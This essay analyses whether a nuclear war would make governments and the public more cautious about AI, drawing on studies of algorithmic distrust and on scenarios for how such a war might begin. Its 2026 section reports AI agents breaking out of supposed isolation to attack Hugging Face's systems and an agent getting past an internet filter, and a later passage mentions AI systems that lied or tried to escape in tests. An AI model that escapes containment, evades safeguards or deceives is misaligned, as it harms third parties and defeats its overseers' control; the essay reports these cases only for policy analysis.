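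Bombs might delay AI development by destroying chip factories and power stations, but this wouldn't reflect greater caution. A limited war would leave many countries untouched, and influence over AI might pass to them. Their reaction is hard to predict. After Fukushima, Germans became slightly more averse to risk, while people in the worst-hit parts of Japan became more willing to take risks. Countries that only watched the war might therefore be more cautious than those that fought, or they might see a chance to overtake them.

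### How distrust spreads from one AI to another

No experiment has tested whether a nuclear disaster makes people distrust AI, but two sets of experiments have tested whether the failure of one AI system makes people distrust others.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people. In a typical study, participants read a news story about a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group then rated how likely another algorithm was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky, and the second group rated how likely another person was to do so. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. In the main studies the gap ranged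 from about 0.3 to 0.65 standard deviations, and it also appeared among people who worked in technology.

The researchers' explanation is that people think algorithms are all much the same. In a study of unemployment benefits, participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 out of 7 and that of people doing the same job at 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the extra distrust. Two small changes to the story removed the effect:

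- When participants read that different contractors had trained the algorithms, which therefore had little in common, they rated another algorithm at 4.64 and another person at 4.45, too small a gap to distinguish from chance.
- When a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help, the rating was 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm on its own.

The first result may have arisen partly because readers did as they were told, since the text practically told them not to generalise. Still, it suggests that a company could limit the damage from another firm's failure by explaining that its own system works differently.

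*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) studied wrongdoing instead of error. In its story, an office assistant deliberately downloads malicious software so that the damage will excuse late work, while in a neutral version the assistant installs ordinary software. In the first experiment, which had 720 participants, the assistant was either a chatbot or a human. The second, which had 684, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. The table shows how prone to immoral acts participants thought each group was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

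| Group | After the neutral story | After the harmful story |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One bad assistant damaged the reputation of other assistants, with no significant difference between humans and AIs. But only the AI's behaviour also damaged the reputation of its wider group. The effect on AIs in general works out at roughly 0.8 standard deviations, and the effect on humans in general at about 0.1, which could easily be chance.

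The double standard may be less unfair than it sounds. People have already met thousands of others, so they learn little about humans in general from one dishonest human assistant. Most people know little about AI systems, so one bad case can reasonably change their minds about them. Even after the harmful story, participants thought AIs were less likely than humans to act immorally.

Both teams measured opinions minutes after people read a short story. Longoni and colleagues also found that people who had read about an algorithm's failure said they would be less likely to apply for benefits that an algorithm calculated, but nobody gave up real money. The distrust also spread only a short way, from one AI to another and often within the same task. Distrust after a nuclear war would spread this way only if people thought an AI had helped to cause the war.

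### AI's own incidents in 2026

Events in 2026 give some idea of how cautious people become about AI without a catastrophe involving another technology. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

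OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September another agent got past an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The company then said it would pause other training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

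On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. The accord includes promises of internal controls and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The pauses slowed OpenAI in a race with its competitors, so they count as caution, although the company could end them whenever it chose. The accord called for much less. Neither was related to nuclear weapons. If a nuclear war broke out now and a strict AI law followed, these incidents would make it hard for historians to tell whether the war had made any difference.

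### Attention, rearmament and revenge

Three things could prevent caution from reaching AI even if survivors were frightened of it.

After a nuclear war, governments would have to secure a ceasefire, feed refugees, account for the remaining warheads and persuade other countries not to build their own. Officials who knew how to negotiate and verify limits on weapons would have little time for AI.

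Critics often say that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this milder version of the problem in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, or read nothing. In two of the experiments, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

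Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who had read about extinction expected those harms to matter less, by 0.42 points out of 10, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In a larger experiment, such readers expected the harms to matter 0.11 points more, a difference well within chance. A commentary on the findings, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, argues that people should generally assume that claims that one worry about AI distracts from another are false.

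A nuclear war would therefore probably not make people worry less about AI, but it could still draw attention away from AI policy. During COVID-19, people worried about the climate as much as before but paid it less attention. Reading five headlines can't reproduce this effect, because it doesn't take up a parliament's time as a war would.

Demand for AI might also grow. Countries at risk of another attack would want faster warning, better interceptors and autonomous drones. Countries that had lost workers would want machines to replace them. After 9/11, American officials rushed to build surveillance systems because they expected them to provide protection, and after a nuclear war many would see AI the same way. A state without reliable electricity could not build much AI, but its allies and rivals might.

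Finally, survivors might learn to fear an enemy rather than technology. A country that had lost two cities would probably spend more time asking who fired the missiles than whether governments can control dangerous inventions. It might then believe that restraint on AI would help the attacker.

### What makes a warning shot work

People who hope that a limited disaster will alert the world to the dangers of AI can answer some of these objections, because people in government can use a shock to pursue a goal they already had. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Iraq, which some American officials had wanted to invade before 9/11 gave them an excuse. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might use a small AI disaster in the same way.

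A nuclear war could give them a similar opportunity, but they would be competing with generals who had plans to rearm. The generals would have an easier case to make, because their proposals would be about the weapons that had just been used.

Writers on AI governance have suggested conditions that an event must meet before it leads to real limits on AI. Three of them matter most here:

- People did not expect it. An event that fits what they already believed gives them no reason to think again.
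- They attribute it to AI. What matters is whom or what people blame, even if they are wrong.
- It provokes a backlash against developing AI, and not a demand for more of it.

A nuclear war would easily meet other conditions on the list, such as being sudden and shocking. But shock is not enough to make people more cautious. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and governments still did surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic.

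Even a disaster that AI did cause might teach the wrong lesson. The supplement gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to design a biological weapon. Companies could reply that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that the world now needed better AI to defend itself. If the terrorist had tricked the system into helping, they could say that it was too stupid to notice and that the solution was a smarter one. The supplement argues that any AI weak enough to leave survivors would be very different from a superintelligence, so people could fear that kind of AI without fearing superintelligence.

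The supplement's main historical example is research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Some scientists suspect that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. The supplement argues that even a small chance of this should have been enough to end the riskiest experiments, yet in August 2025 such work continued "largely unfettered" around the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop paying for it. The example is not decisive because nobody has established where the virus came from, so it may only confirm that people need to agree on a cause before they will act.

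The supplement also described the world's reaction to earlier warning signs, such as AI systems that lied or tried to escape in tests, as "a collective shrug". That was a fair description in 2025, but OpenAI's pauses a year later were a stronger reaction. Nobody had died, but investigators knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, which suggests that attribution can matter more than the number of victims.

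### A regional war without AI

Caution about AI would probably depend more on how the war began, and what people thought AI had done in it, than on the number of dead. In one possible war, two neighbouring countries fight over a disputed border, and one fires nuclear weapons when its army begins to lose. Between them they destroy a dozen cities. Human commanders make every important decision, using equipment designed decades earlier.

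A nuclear war would horrify people everywhere, but they would most likely conclude that nuclear weapons are too dangerous, or that the two governments involved were too dangerous to have them. They would learn nothing surprising about AI and would have no reason to blame it for the war. Many would become more careful, but only about nuclear weapons.

Some people might become afraid of dangerous technology in general, but a passing mood like the one in Johnson and Tversky's experiments is unlikely to last through years of negotiation. People who already feared AI would give speeches comparing it to the war. Their best chance of making others cautious would be to persuade them that an arms race had caused the war and that AI companies and governments were in another one.

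The most probable change to AI policy is small. Other nuclear powers might join the agreement Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden made in 2024 to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. That would be an obvious promise to offer after a war, and most of them would give up little by making it.

### A war that began with a false alarm

Suppose an AI system in a country's early warning network falsely reports incoming missiles. An officer has a few minutes to check and accepts the report, and the government fires back.

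A false alarm nearly led to nuclear war without modern AI. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Messmer (2025) recounts in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack was unlikely to involve only five. He also knew the system was new and barely tested, so he did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles.

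Messmer sees new dangers in warning systems built on neural networks, which find patterns in data in ways that people struggle to explain. An officer might not be able to work out why the system had raised the alarm. Developers would also have very little data from real nuclear crises to train the system on, so it might misinterpret the signals during one.

A war that began this way would meet the conditions for a warning shot better than any other war. Few people expect a computer error to destroy cities, and many would blame AI, perhaps even if the faulty system had followed simple rules that programmers wrote. The experiments suggest that distrust would spread to other AI systems.

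The resulting caution could still fall well short of a general limit on AI. Chatbot companies would say their products had nothing in common with a missile sensor, and governments would promise to put people back in charge. In Longoni and colleagues' studies, claims of both kinds removed the extra distrust.

Human control is also only a partial remedy. Messmer notes that American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were involved. An officer had approved the alarm in the imagined war, too. But a promise of human control is easy to understand and make, and rivals would accept it far more readily than a halt to AI development.

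The most likely lesson is therefore that AI should be kept out of nuclear command. If the new caution also extended to similar systems, such as software that selects targets for conventional weapons, that would be a gradient effect. A broader reaction is more plausible here than after a war without AI, and might depend on the investigation. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe and changed the spacecraft. If investigators could explain the false alarm as precisely, people would have good reason to fear that one fault and little else. Otherwise, it would be reasonable to worry about every system built the same way, including commercial ones.

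Developers might still use the mystery to argue that a more advanced system would have recognised sunlight. The supplement warns of this reply.

### A war that AI seemed to limit

Suppose instead that a country fires 100 nuclear missiles and the target country's AI-directed defences stop 85. Fifteen cities burn, and everyone knows it could have been far worse.

Most people would conclude that they needed more AI. They would be surprised by how much AI could do and would credit it with saving lives, as many Americans credited the atomic bomb after 1945, so they would turn against anyone who had tried to slow AI down. Countries without AI defences would hurry to acquire them, and their enemies would look for AI that could defeat those defences.

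Survivors might also trust AI too much in other fields. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reprints the summary of experiments in which people expected AI to find the same tasks hard that humans do. When it succeeded at something hard for a person, they concluded too readily that it would do well at other tasks. An AI that hit dozens of missiles in a few minutes would have done something no person could, so survivors might assume that the same kind of technology could safely run a power grid or an economy.

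The defences might not deserve the credit. Some of the missiles might have failed by themselves, and the government and the manufacturer would both want to praise the defences. But AI could help in a crisis. Messmer thinks it might give leaders more time to decide, if they understood its limits. Either way, people would probably be less cautious about AI than they were before the war.

| | No AI involved | False alarm from AI | AI defences limit the damage |
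|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising about AI? | No | Yes | Yes, in its favour |
| Would people blame AI? | No | Probably | No, they would praise it |
| Backlash against AI? | Very little | Yes, mainly against military uses | Unlikely |
| Likeliest lesson | Control nuclear weapons, or the states that used them | Keep AI out of nuclear command | Build more AI for defence |

A real war could combine these stories. Defences might stop missiles launched because of a false alarm, and each side would then stress the part that suited it.

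### The missing forecast

Forecasters have published estimates of the chance of nuclear war and of an AI catastrophe, but there seems to be no published forecast of how much a nuclear war would change the risk from AI. The closest figures, from comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, address a different question.

A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* discussed "lock-in", in which AI makes a government or a set of values permanent. The commenter would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to lock-in this century were below 1 in 100 million. If the chance of a nuclear war is 20%, that means lock-in would follow fewer than 1 in 20 million such wars, which is a very confident guess about an event with no precedent. Another commenter, on the *Nuclear weapons problem profile*, noted that estimates of the long-term damage from nuclear war can include slightly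 worse values in a locked-in AI. Those estimates combine so many kinds of loss that nobody could extract a figure for AI from them.

There is almost as little research on the effects of AI disasters. A commenter discussing *Nearterm extinction risk from AI is wildly closer to total AI x-risk* knew of little work on how a minor AI catastrophe would affect the chance of a final one.

Comparing forecasts of AI limits with and without a nuclear war would not show how much caution transfers from nuclear war to AI. A forecasting site could ask how likely the United States and China are to adopt binding limits on AI within five years of a nuclear war, and how likely they are to do so if no war happens. But if advanced AI makes nuclear war more likely, as *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues, a world that has just had a nuclear war is also more likely to have advanced AI, and its governments might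 limit AI for that reason alone.
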